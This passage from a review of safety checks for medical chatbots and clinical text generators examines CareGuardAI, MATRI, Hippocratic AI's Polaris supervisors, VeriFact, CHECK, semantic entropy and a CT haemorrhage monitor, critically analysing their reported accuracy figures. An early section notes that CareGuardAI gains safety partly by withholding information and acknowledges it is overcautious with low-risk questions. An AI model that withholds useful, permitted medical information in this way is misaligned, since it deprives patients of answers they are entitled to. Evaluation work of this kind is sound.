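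Nasarian and colleagues tested the hallucination evaluator separately on 200 samples with known true and hallucinated answers, and its AUC was 0.77. It reads only the question and the answer, with no reference text, and it was worst at spotting plausible errors. An evaluator this weak can't establish that 99.5% of answers are free of hallucination.

The controller probably accounts for most of the safety gain. On 466 questions written to provoke unsafe answers, its instructions alone cut the share of answers with unsafe advice from 19.7% to 2.8%. The rewriting step was used for about 1% of questions or fewer. The gain might be smaller with a stronger model than GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024.

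Much of this safety comes from giving patients less information, and a chatbot that told every patient to see a doctor would probably score very well on these tests. One test patient, six months pregnant, asked about taking aspirin. GPT-4o mini's unsupervised answer recommended asking a doctor, and added that doctors may advise low doses for women at risk of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) but usually advise against high doses. The paper classes this answer as high-risk, although it broadly matches the guidelines the paper cites. CareGuardAI's version told the patient to ask an obstetrician or midwife and mentioned risks without specifying them. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system can be too cautious with low-risk questions.

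### MATRI's fixed replies for emergencies

MATRI, a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India, doesn't use a language model to write its emergency messages. Carnegie Mellon University developed it with clinical and public-health partners and Nivi, the company whose WhatsApp platform it runs on. The paper *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Nivi staff, describes two checks.

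The check before the answer searches the user's message for phrases such as "heavy bleeding", without using a generative model. It ignores a match if a word like "no" or "without" comes shortly before it. If no phrase matches, it measures how similar the message is to 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. High similarity counts as an emergency and moderate similarity as a need for same-day care. When the check flags an emergency, the user receives only a message that experts wrote in advance, such as an instruction to seek emergency care at once or a referral to a crisis line.

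If the message passes, a language model writes an answer from medical guidelines. The answer must begin with a label that classifies the case as a medical emergency, a mental-health crisis, domestic violence, a need for same-day care, or none of these. The software reads the label and, if it indicates an emergency, replaces the answer with the expert-written message.

Jha and colleagues tested both checks on 150 invented patients in each of three languages, English, Hindi and Assamese:

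| Care the patient needed | Cases | Escalated | Not escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 135 | 131 (97%) | 4 |
| Same day | 135 | 108 (80%) | 27 |
| Neither | 180 | 24 (13%) | 156 |

The 97% includes 14 emergencies that the system classed as needing care the same day. The system both recognised the emergency and gave it the right urgency in 117 of 135 cases (87%). A woman with heavy bleeding, for example, could be told to see someone that day when she needs emergency care.

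The language model's label accounted for 160 of the 263 escalations, so the system depends heavily on it. The same model writes the answer and the label, so if it fails to recognise a danger sign, it will probably give both a bad answer and a reassuring label. For that reason the label is not, strictly speaking, an oversight layer. Changing the model also changes the check. The offline tests used GPT-4 Turbo, but the live service started in January 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the detection rates above may not apply to the version that patients use.

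Among 781 real questions from the platform, 17 triggered a fixed message. Three experts judged 15 of those decisions correct and two too cautious. The low number of triggers suggests that false alarms are much rarer in ordinary use than in the test, where the rate was 13%. But the experts reviewed only the questions that triggered a message, so the number of emergencies the system missed among the other 764 is unknown.

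The fixed messages were at first available only in English. In the live trial, Jha and colleagues compared MATRI with an older chatbot by assigning about 15,000 users to each. MATRI's users sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages, which measures engagement, not safety. The team also reviews live conversations every week for missed emergencies and other failures.

### Several models supervising one speaker

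Hippocratic AI's telephone agents work under much tighter time limits. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, in which one language model talks to the patient while specialist models, such as one for medicines and another for laboratory results, follow the conversation. If a patient with chronic kidney disease mentions taking ibuprofen, the medicines model can send the speaking model a warning that such patients should avoid it.

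The speaking model has to wait for a specialist when its reply depends on the specialist's result, such as a value from the patient's record. Other specialists work in the background, and their findings reach the speaking model only at a later turn. This avoids a pause, but the patient may already have heard wrong advice that the speaking model then has to correct. The system discards findings that arrive too late to be relevant. A specialist can also raise a false alarm, which puts an irrelevant instruction into the speaking model's prompt.

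"Supervision" is a slightly misleading word because, in the 2024 paper's procedure, the specialists contribute before the speaking model composes its reply, and no step checks the finished reply before the patient hears it. The company has since added such checks for particular tasks. For instance, when an agent quotes an insurance policy, an LLM judge compares the drafted answer with the policy text and can force a revision.

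By 2026 the system had more than 30 supervising models. The company's paper from that year reports these error rates for Polaris 4, the version then in use:

| Task | Speaking model alone | With the supervising models |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results and vital signs | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Medicines | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Escalation to a human | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Booking appointments | 13.7% | 0.1% |

These are company-run evaluations, and the table doesn't give the number of calls each rate is based on. Confirming an error rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, would take tens of thousands of carefully reviewed cases.

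The 0.07% error rate for escalation is apparently a share of all calls, because the error rates for laboratory results, medicines and escalation add up to roughly the 0.1% that the paper reports for all connected calls. Most calls contain nothing to escalate. In August 2025 the system escalated 0.77% of them, including 0.26% that needed an immediate transfer to a person. If all the escalation errors were missed escalations, and all the actual escalations were justified, the system would have missed about one in twelve of the calls that needed a human. Some of the errors may have been unnecessary escalations, in which case it missed fewer.

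Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 5.0*, a product page for the next version, supports the suspicion that the denominator matters. It reports escalation safety scores of 95.56% for Polaris 4 and 99.75% for Polaris 5 on the company's own benchmark. Polaris 4's score implies an error rate of 4.4%, about 60 times the 0.07% rate. The benchmark probably concentrates on calls with urgent symptoms, which would make it more informative about how the system handles an emergency.

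The company has also had clinicians test the system by telephone. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* covers 307,000 calls with 6,234 US nurses and physicians, and reports a correct-advice rate of 99.38% for Polaris 3. It reports 96.79% for the first version, whereas the company's 2026 paper reports 93.23%. Both sources show steady improvement, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

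Escalation takes up staff time, and the company reduced it from 3.4% of calls in June 2025 to 0.77% in August. At 10,000 calls a day, staff would handle 77 cases instead of 340. The drop could mean fewer false alarms or more missed emergencies. The company reports that errors fell over the same period from 0.5% of calls to 0.1%, which favours the first explanation if its reviewers caught the missed emergencies.

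The target in the 2026 paper is for the agent to start speaking within about a second of the patient finishing. The company's product page lists delays of 2.1 seconds for Polaris 4 and 1.5 seconds for Polaris 5, so neither version meets that target. The page doesn't list the time spent on supervision separately from speech recognition and other steps.

The company also does not publish what supervision costs. Its chief executive, Munjal Shah, told NVIDIA, which sells the chips, that an earlier version ran 21 models to supervise the one that talks, and that "we use up a ton" of computing. The product page advertises clinical calls from $9 an hour and administrative calls from $5. These prices cover the entire service, but they suggest that running dozens of models alongside a conversation is affordable. Time is the tighter constraint on a telephone call, because every check that has to finish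 before the agent speaks lengthens the silence.

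## Checking statements against the patient's record

VeriFact, a Stanford checker, compares each statement in a text about a patient with that patient's own notes. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested it on the part of a discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. *NEJM AI* published the final version of the study in December 2025.

### From a summary to a verdict

One of the test summaries is about a 77-year-old man with acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, wrote the summary from his notes. It includes the sentence "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated." Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure during an infection, and vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure. Intubation means putting a tube into the windpipe, usually so that a machine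 can breathe for the patient.

VeriFact checks the summary in four steps:

1. The same Llama model rewrites the summary as short claims that each make one assertion. The sentence above becomes two claims, one giving septic shock as the reason for the vasopressors and one giving it as the reason for the intubation. The whole summary yields 30 claims.
2. The model splits every note in the patient's record in the same way. A database stores the resulting statements as facts, each with the date and type of the note it came from.
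3. For each claim, the system searches the database for facts with a similar meaning or the same words. Another model ranks the results, and the system keeps up to 50.
4. Llama, now acting as an LLM judge, reads the claim and the retrieved facts. It answers Supported if the facts fully bear the claim out, Not Supported if they contradict it or support only part of it, and Not Addressed if they don't mention it. It also gives a reason.

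For the intubation claim, the search found nursing notes recording that staff had intubated the man "for the procedure", probably the one that drained his bile duct, and had removed the tube shortly after he returned to intensive care. The judge labelled the claim Not Supported. A doctor who believed the summary would think the infection had left the patient unable to breathe on his own.

The judge labeled 27 of the 30 claims as Supported. It labeled the claim that the man had been vomiting as Not Addressed. It labeled a history of cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) as Not Supported, on the grounds that the retrieved facts did not mention one. That verdict should have been Not Addressed under the system's definitions.

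When a statement lacks support, VeriFact tends to label it Not Supported where clinicians would label it Not Addressed. Chung and colleagues wanted to keep the two labels separate because they call for different responses. A contradiction needs correcting, whereas a statement missing from the record may be a hallucination or new information that the clinician wants to add. Since VeriFact doesn't separate them reliably, a hospital would probably do better to use the same alert for both and show the clinician the retrieved facts.

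The judge's instructions allow some medical inference. In one worked example, "severe cardiac disease" counts as supported because a scan showed the heart pumping out only 23% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. Another example wrongly describes an HbA1c of 6.8% as normal. HbA1c measures average blood sugar over recent months, and doctors usually diagnose diabetes from 6.5%. The verdict in that example is still correct, because 6.8% doesn't indicate poorly controlled diabetes.

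*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) gives its judge much stricter instructions. The judge may not use outside medical knowledge to decide whether a claim is plausible, and it has to treat certainty as part of the claim. If the reference mentions pneumonia only as a possibility, a summary that states it as a fact counts as contradicting it.

### How splitting goes wrong

The first sentence of the cholangitis summary gives the patient's age and sex, his diagnosis, three symptoms and four earlier illnesses. VeriFact split it into nine claims and flagged two of them, the vomiting and the cardiomyopathy. A system that checked whole sentences could only have flagged all nine together, leaving the clinician to work out which were in doubt.

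But the splitter can also introduce errors. Another summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had not found. The splitter turned part of this into the claim that the heart ultrasound "showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis", an infection around the eye that a heart ultrasound can't detect or rule out.

Splitting at full stops avoids this problem, but doctors write in fragments, lists and instructions, and 19.8% of the sentences from physician-written summaries were not statements that anyone could judge true or false. "Found to be supratherapeutic", for example, doesn't identify what was too high. When Llama rewrote the same summaries as claims, the share fell to 0.4%.

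The splitter may also miss claims, which then go unchecked. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, measured this for a checker that uses no language model. Its splitter captured 92.9% of the claims annotators identified by hand, so about one claim in 14 was not checked. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, treat splitting as a core part of any such evaluation and built a dataset around it. A checker's published accuracy usually covers only the claims its splitter produced.

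### How retrieval affects the verdict

VeriFact's results depend heavily on what the search finds. In its weakest version, the system searched only notes from the current admission, matched by meaning alone and gave the judge five facts. Its verdicts on the claims in Llama's summaries agreed with clinicians' labels 60.6% of the time. With the same judge and claims, agreement rose to 88.8% when the system searched the patient's whole record, used a better search method and gave the judge 50 facts. A true claim looks unsupported when the search misses the evidence for it, so poor retrieval probably causes mostly false alarms.

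The records in this test were short. The typical patient had 25 notes of about 375 words each, or some 9,000 words in all, which a current model can read in full without any search. The notes come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, which lacks notes from ordinary wards, the emergency department and outpatient clinics. Chung and colleagues expect similar performance on other hospitals' records because they didn't train any of the models on medical text. That may be too optimistic for a patient with years of notes, because the search would have to pick its 50 facts from a much larger number.

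The verdict can depend on how the same facts are presented. One claim was that "Taking Ambien instead of methadone led to the patient's altered mental state". (Ambien is a sleeping pill and methadone an opioid.) When the system listed the seven facts it had retrieved by relevance, the judge answered Not Supported, because doctors' notes attributed the confusion to an infection. When it listed them by date, with the dates shown, the judge answered Supported and cited a nurse's note that the patient had taken Ambien instead of methadone. The second verdict looks wrong, since the nurse did not attribute his confusion to this.

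On average, the order and the dates made little difference, and Chung and colleagues concluded that the judge was insensitive to them. But an average can stay the same while individual verdicts flip in both directions, and a clinician who gets an alarm on one run but not on the next has good reason to distrust both results.

### What 92.7% agreement means

The test set has 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Each patient has two summaries of the same stay, one that Llama wrote and one from the physician's original discharge summary. The team split each summary into claims and, separately, into sentences. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) have since released an updated version, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, with 13,070 statements.

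Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference. Other clinicians settled the 478 statements on which all three had chosen different labels. The initial labelling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. At that pace, a clinician would need more than an hour to check a typical Llama summary, which contains 28 claims in 164 words. A doctor who already knew the patient would be faster, but carefully checking every statement would still take far longer than most doctors can spend on a draft.

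| Agreement | Llama's summaries, claims | Llama's summaries, sentences | Physicians' summaries, claims | Physicians' summaries, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between clinicians, all statements | 88.5% | 84.7% | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Between clinicians, where at least one chose Not Supported | 34.0% | 31.4% | 33.2% | 32.1% |
| Between VeriFact's best version and the reference label | 88.8% | 92.7% | 64.9% | 66.8% |

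On claims, VeriFact's figure is 88.8%, almost the same as the clinicians' best of 88.5%. The preprint suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, but it compares the clinicians' figure for claims with VeriFact's best figure, 92.7%, which is for sentences.

Even that comparison is biased in VeriFact's favour, because the clinicians' figure measures agreement between two individuals who both make mistakes, whereas VeriFact's measures agreement with a majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes. Suppose there are only two possible labels, each clinician matches the reference with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians then agree when both match the reference or both miss it, which has probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree on 88.5% of claims, an average clinician matches the reference on about 94%, compared with VeriFact's 89%. For sentences,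 the same calculation gives about 92%, about the same as VeriFact's figure. These estimates are rough, partly because there were three labels, but they suggest that VeriFact is about as good as a clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on claims.

A checker can also agree with clinicians often while catching very few errors. If clinicians consider 92% of statements supported, a checker that always answers Supported will agree with them 92% of the time and catch no errors. VeriFact's test was close to this case. Chung and colleagues report raw and chance-corrected agreement, which together imply that clinicians considered between 87% and 96% of the claims in Llama's summaries supported. When the team merged the two negative labels, VeriFact agreed with clinicians on 89.3% of those claims, and a checker that always answered Supported might have done just as well.

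VeriFact catches some errors, including the wrong reason for the intubation, but its agreement figures don't show what share it catches. A hospital would need to know its detection rate and precision for unsupported statements. The paper plots both but doesn't give the values in its text.

Those two measures would also depend on labels that clinicians often disagreed about. On claims that at least one clinician had labeled Not Supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. This low rate is partly arithmetic, because when one of three clinicians dissents, only one of the three possible pairs agrees. But selecting claims the same way hardly affects agreement for the Supported label, which was still 88.7% among claims in Llama's summaries that at least one clinician had labeled Supported.

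The figures imply that all three clinicians chose Not Supported for only about 6% of the 3,402 statements where at least one did. For some of the others, the clinicians disagreed only about which negative label to use. For many, though, one clinician saw an error where another saw none, so the list of errors depends partly on which three clinicians reviewed the statements.

Using a different judge can also change the results. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) used VeriFact's data to test a method for training models to write fewer unsupported claims. Two automated judges scored the summaries, but their rates of Not Supported were not on a common scale, so the study compares summaries only when the same judge scored them. For the same reason, a hospital can't rank two products by their rates of unsupported claims if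 the vendors used different judges. The study also reports the length of the summaries and the number of supported claims, which helps show whether a model improved its score by writing less.

VeriFact did much worse on the physicians' summaries, largely because the physicians knew things that the notes in the database did not contain. They had talked to the patient and colleagues and had read notes from other departments. Merging the two negative labels raises agreement on the physicians' claims to 79.2%, still ten points below the figure for Llama's claims. This kind of checker would also tend to flag anything a clinician adds to a draft from the bedside, which is a reason to run it before the clinician starts editing.

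### Fixed rules instead of a judge

Zeba and colleagues designed their checker so that the same input always gets the same verdict. It breaks each claim into four parts, such as a medicine (metoprolol), what the claim describes about it (the dose), the value (50 mg daily) and the time (at discharge). It then finds the most similar statement in the record and applies fixed rules:

- A claim fails if the summary denies something that the record affirms, or the reverse.
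- Numbers and units have to match, so a creatinine of 1.2 fails if the record gives 2.1 (creatinine is a blood test of kidney function).
- Events have to be in the same order as in the record.
- Two incompatible states can't hold at the same time, such as eating normally and taking nothing by mouth.
- Some facts require others. A summary that mentions pneumonia, for example, should also mention antibiotics.

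A sixth rule looks for important facts in the record that the summary leaves out.

The team tested the checker on 3,786 claims from 104 summaries and reports a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. Both figures measure how well it recognises supported claims. For errors, the counts give a different picture:

| | Checker flags the claim | Checker passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 656 | 288 | 944 |
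| Supported claims | 502 | 2,340 | 2,842 |
| Total | 1,158 | 2,628 | 3,786 |

The checker caught 69.5% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 17.7% of supported ones, so 57% of its flags were correct. A clinician would see about 11 flags per summary, five of them false. If 12% of claims were unsupported, about the share that a detector flagged in Epic's summaries, only 35% of the flags would be correct. The checker classified 79% of claims correctly, compared with the 75% it would have scored by passing every claim.

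Some of the other results are hard to reconcile. A quarter of the claims, about nine per summary, count as unsupported, yet two clinicians rated 97 of the 104 summaries as consistent with the patient's record. Most of the unsupported claims may have been trivial, but that would mean most of the correct flags were also trivial.

The team also removed each rule in turn and reports that recall fell every time, to 0.66 without the rule on numbers. The procedure described in the paper can't produce this result, because a claim has to pass every rule to count as supported. Removing a rule can only let more claims through, so recall for supported claims can't fall.

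The test probably overstates how well the checker works, too. Clinicians reviewed the extracted claims to reduce errors before the checker used them, which nobody would do in routine care. A clinician also seems to have reviewed the checker's verdicts instead of labelling every claim independently. This may have inflated agreement, as it may have in the scribe audit.

A clinician can verify a fixed rule's flag for mismatched numbers in seconds, but fixed rules only cover what their designers anticipated. The rule that pneumonia requires antibiotics is wrong for many viral pneumonias. The four-part format has no place for a cause, so this checker would probably pass the claim that a patient was intubated because of septic shock, since the record confirms the intubation. Rules look most useful for doses, laboratory values and dates, with a language model handling reasons and interpretations.

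### Database queries and quotations

Much of a patient's record consists of tables, with a row for each prescription or test result. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) checks claims against such tables by turning each claim into a database query. In the paper's example, the claim is "patient was given a vasodilator" (a drug that widens blood vessels). The system first matches "vasodilator" to its entry in a standard medical vocabulary. A language model then writes a query that combines the patient's medication table with a table of general medical knowledge. The query returns True because the patient received nitroprusside, which the knowledge table lists as a vasodilator.

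The database does the matching, so the language model can write the query without reading the patient's data. A query also handles time better than a search by meaning. To check whether a patient took blood thinners in the past 12 hours, a query can compare timestamps, whereas a search by meaning would rate a note about blood thinners from last month as very similar to the claim.

A badly written query can still return an answer. If a query finds no record of a vasodilator, the patient may not have received one, or the query may have looked in the wrong table. Queries also can't find information recorded only in free text, which is probably where the reason for an intubation would be.

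Zeba and colleagues list an accuracy of 70.65% for Claude 2, a 2023 model, on claims about MIMIC-III patients, and 78.62% for the same model with DOSSIER. They rank their own checker first with 79.13%, but that lead is too small to mean much, and the systems were apparently tested on different claims. The eight-point gain from adding DOSSIER's queries to Claude 2 is more informative because the model stays the same.

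Another approach, tested in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), requires the model that writes the text to back its clinical claims with verbatim quotations. Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the source, which rules out invented quotations, but it can't confirm that the quotation supports the claim. Depending on the model, quotations fully supported 33.8% to 79.0% of the claims that had at least one genuine quotation. Most of the rest were partly supported, for instance because the claim added a detail that the quotation lacked. A language model made these judgements, and two people each labelled 70 cases to validate it.

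A quotation still saves the clinician a search. But a quotation that supports most of a claim could make the unsupported part harder to notice, so a judge should probably check the quotations as well.

### When the record is wrong

VeriFact instructs its judge to treat the retrieved facts as correct, but sometimes they are wrong. If a clinician signs a note with an invented allergy, like the aspirin allergy in the scribe audit, the allergy enters the record as a fact. VeriFact would then probably pass a later summary that repeats the allergy and flag a correct one that states the patient has no allergies.

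Copying makes such errors harder to remove. Clinicians often start a note by copying the previous one, so a statement that was true on Monday can still be in Thursday's note when it is no longer true. Chung and colleagues point out that correcting an error in a new note leaves the old note in place, where the search can still find it.

VeriFact removes duplicate facts only when their wording is identical. In the cholangitis case, the judge received both "The patient was intubated for the procedure" and "The patient was intubated for the procedures", from nursing notes with the same timestamp. This fact was apparently right, but a repeated mistake could also fill several of the 50 places and look like independent confirmation.

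When notes conflict, a single verdict hides the disagreement. His doctors wrote that the patient who took Ambien had an infection, and one added that his pain medicines might have complicated the confusion. Showing the clinician these notes with their dates would be more useful than either of the judge's two verdicts. A checker could also compare notes with the prescription table and report any mismatch, which might expose some errors in the record itself.

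If a patient is new to a hospital and nobody has imported the earlier notes, VeriFact will label much of an accurate summary Not Addressed. These alarms will be most frequent for patients with the least in their records, so clinicians will have little to check them against.

As hospitals use more AI-written notes, checkers will increasingly compare one model's text with another's. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* examines how later models respond to AI-written notes that are bloated or overstate a diagnosis. Suppose an AI scribe changes a doctor's "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" and the doctor signs the note. A later summary that states the diagnosis as fact would match the note, so even a judge using that study's strict rule about certainty would pass it. To catch the change, a checker has to compare the scribe's draft with the consultation before the note enters the record.

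## Checking medical answers against knowledge sources and other models

VeriFact checks statements against a patient's record, which can show whether the patient takes isotretinoin, an acne drug, but not whether the drug is safe in pregnancy. To check a general medical answer, a system can instead compare it with a medical database, repeat the question to see whether the answer changes, or consult other models. CHECK, a system from the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida and the University of California, San Francisco, combines these methods.

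### How CHECK reaches a verdict

Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, developed CHECK on questions about clinical trials. It works in four stages:

1. **Database.** The team had Llama 3.3 70B turn about 68,000 entries in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, into structured summaries. An LLM judge compares each answer with the relevant summary twice, once to see whether the summary supports it and once to see whether the summary contradicts it. If neither is the case, the database has a coverage gap.
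2. **Stability.** Five language models process the finished answer, and each calculates how probable every successive word was. A classifier (a statistical model trained on labelled answers) looks for two warning signs. One is probability spread thinly over many possible words, which suggests that the models have little to go on. The other is sharp disagreement between the models, which suggests that the answer is one model's invention.
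3. **Combined verdict.** Fixed rules compare the two results.
4. **Experts.** People review the unresolved cases, and their corrections go back into the database and the classifier.

| Database | Classifier | What CHECK does |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Fact | Confirms the answer |
| Hallucination | Hallucination | Flags the answer, which a model can then rewrite |
| Hallucination | Fact | Alerts the user and sends the answer to a person |
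| Fact | Hallucination | Alerts the user and sends the answer to a person |
| Coverage gap | Either | Uses the classifier's verdict and asks a person to confirm it |

The two methods should catch different errors. If all five models learned the same falsehood from their training data, the answer will look stable and only the database can catch the error. The classifier is the only method that can flag an error on a subject missing from the database.

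### The fall from 31% to 0.3%

The paper's main result is that CHECK cut Llama's hallucination rate from 31% to 0.3%. The test had 1,500 answers, from 15 questions about each of 100 trials. Llama answered every question three times, with different information each time:

| What Llama read | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Contradictory verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's title | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
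| The full registry entry | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| CHECK's summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The fall comes from giving Llama the summary in place of the title, and the classifier and the experts did not contribute to it. The judge marked the answers against the same summaries, so Llama had already been given the correct answers. The 15 questions also match the summaries' 15 headings, such as "Eligibility Criteria" and "Primary Outcome", so Llama mostly had to find the right entry and repeat it.

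Llama also wrote the summaries and judged the answers, and a mistake in a summary would pass through all three steps unnoticed. In one example from the paper's supplement, a trial of an experimental drug for childhood brain tumours had 11 patients and no comparison group, yet the generated conclusion calls it "successful in demonstrating the efficacy and safety" of the drug. A judge that relied on this conclusion would confirm an answer recommending the treatment.

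Clinical trials are also unusually easy to check, because each one has an official entry and the test questions are about its contents. Most questions from clinicians and patients have no such entry. Guidelines conflict and change, and the right answer often depends on the patient. A database for general medicine would probably have many more gaps, and CHECK sends every answer that falls into a gap to a person. Even for trials, 16% of the answers based on the full registry entry fell into a gap.

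### Does the classifier carry over?

The classifier doesn't need a database when it runs, so it has a better chance of working in other areas of medicine. Its AUC is almost the same on three kinds of material:

| Material | Where the errors came from | AUC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about trials | Llama's own mistakes | 0.95 | 66% | 4% |
| Descriptions of disorders | GPT-4o, told to write false versions | 0.96 | 97% | 21% |
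| US medical licensing questions | The exam's wrong options | 0.95 | 94% | 21% |

Although the AUCs were similar, the classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4% on trials, which the team used for training, to 21% on the disorders. A hospital that set its alarm threshold using one subject could get five times as many false alarms on another. The exam result is weaker evidence that the classifier works across subjects, because the team apparently retrained it for those questions. When the team split the disorder descriptions into individual claims, the AUC fell to 0.76.

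The classifier's detection rate was lowest on the only natural errors in the table, the hallucinated answers about trials, where it missed 28 of 82. Errors written on request may be easier to catch, because a model told to write a false statement usually contradicts something it has learned. In a further test on medical conversations, GPT-4o rewrote sound answers as false ones. When asked whether each text contained a hallucination, GPT-4o was right 96.2% of the time, and the classifier's best version reached 98.4%. *MedHallu* (2025), a medical benchmark, found that the hallucinations that fool language models tend to be close in meaning to the true answer.

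CHECK's most useful result may be its ranking of real answers by risk. GPT-4o answered the licensing questions, and the classifier scored its answers. Accuracy was above 96% among the 30% of answers with the lowest risk scores and between 70% and 87% among the 40% with the highest. The team then had GPT-4o answer each question in the riskiest 40% twelve times and took the majority answer. Overall accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.1%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 1,273. The paper reports a gain of five percentage points, but most of that came from asking GPT-4o to reason step by step, which doesn't require CHECK.

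### Semantic entropy

A simpler stability test uses only the model that gave the answer, which is asked the same question repeatedly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. When asked for the drug's target, a model sometimes named G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation.

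Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. The system asks the question several times and groups answers that imply each other, so "It targets KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib blocks the G12C form of KRAS" count as one answer. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all groups.

Suppose a model answers ten times, naming G12C six times, G12D three times and G12V once. With logarithms to base 10, the entropy is:

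−(0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.3 × log 0.3 + 0.1 × log 0.1) = 0.13 + 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.39

| Ten invented answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All G12C (correct) | 0 |
| Six G12C, three G12D, one G12V | 0.39 |
| Ten different answers | 1 |
| All G12D (wrong) | 0 |

The last row shows the method's main weakness: a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times scores the same as one that is right ten times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and say the method detects only arbitrary errors. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, its average AUC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for a method that has the model estimate whether its own answer is true.

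*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested discrete semantic entropy on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times, and the system rejected any question whose answers had an entropy above 0.3. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but only 334 questions remained. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.8%, with 499 questions remaining.

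These figures imply that the filter blocked about 77% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 43% of GPT-4.1's. It also blocked about 30% of GPT-4o's correct answers and 18% of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 answered more consistently, but its consistent answers were often wrong. On 125 questions about abnormalities in an image, 31 of its answers passed the filter, and 28 of those were wrong.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such repeated errors using science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. It can do worse than chance because a repeated error always has an entropy of zero, while some correct answers vary a little.

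In the same study, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

The method also takes a lot of computation. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, so 15 answers make 105 pairs (*Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, 2025). The paper's estimator needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance. Where the model's word probabilities are available, a system can use them without querying the model again. For GPT-4o on medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports an AUC of 0.87 for this approach. A paragraph of advice is harder to score than these exam answers, which are single letters.

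### Five submodels and a brain scan

A system can also compare the outputs of different models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) at Stanford did this for a commercial product that looks for intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) on CT scans. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, they trained five image-recognition networks with different designs to do the same job. Each network classifies the scan as showing a haemorrhage or not, and the monitor counts how many match the product's result. This requires no access to the product's inner workings.

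The team tested the monitor on 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed a haemorrhage:

| | All five submodels agree with the product | At least one disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product wrong | 138 | 454 | 592 |
| Product right | 1,479 | 848 | 2,327 |
| Total | 1,617 | 1,302 | 2,919 |

The product was wrong on 20% of all scans but on only 8.5% of those where every submodel agreed with it. An alarm triggered by any disagreement would have caught 77% of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 36%.

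The 138 unanimous errors make up 23% of the product's errors, though Fang and colleagues describe them as a small share of the scans. Most also seem to be missed haemorrhages, the dangerous kind of error, because the paper's counts match the number of scans with a haemorrhage only if the product and all five submodels missed one in 117 of the 138 scans. The unanimous errors typically involved very faint bleeding or features that closely resembled it. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous agreement could give a radiologist false confidence in such cases.

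The team doesn't recommend an alarm for every disagreement. When the product reports no haemorrhage, the monitor flags the case for closer review only if all five submodels detect one. Even with this rule, the false alarms outweighed the gain in accuracy when only 5% or 15% of patients had a haemorrhage.

### Two direct tests on medical text

Advice in prose is harder to compare than yes-or-no readings of a scan, as an Irish and American study found. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) invented a 23-year-old woman who thinks she may be pregnant while taking isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. GPT-4o answered her question. GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM-70B, an open-weight medical model, then each checked the answer, and three pharmacists checked it independently.

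The pharmacists found 16 claims and rated 13 true and three mostly true. Each model found 13 claims and rated them all true. The study reports 86% agreement, but the answer contained no false claims, so a checker that rated every claim true would have done just as well.

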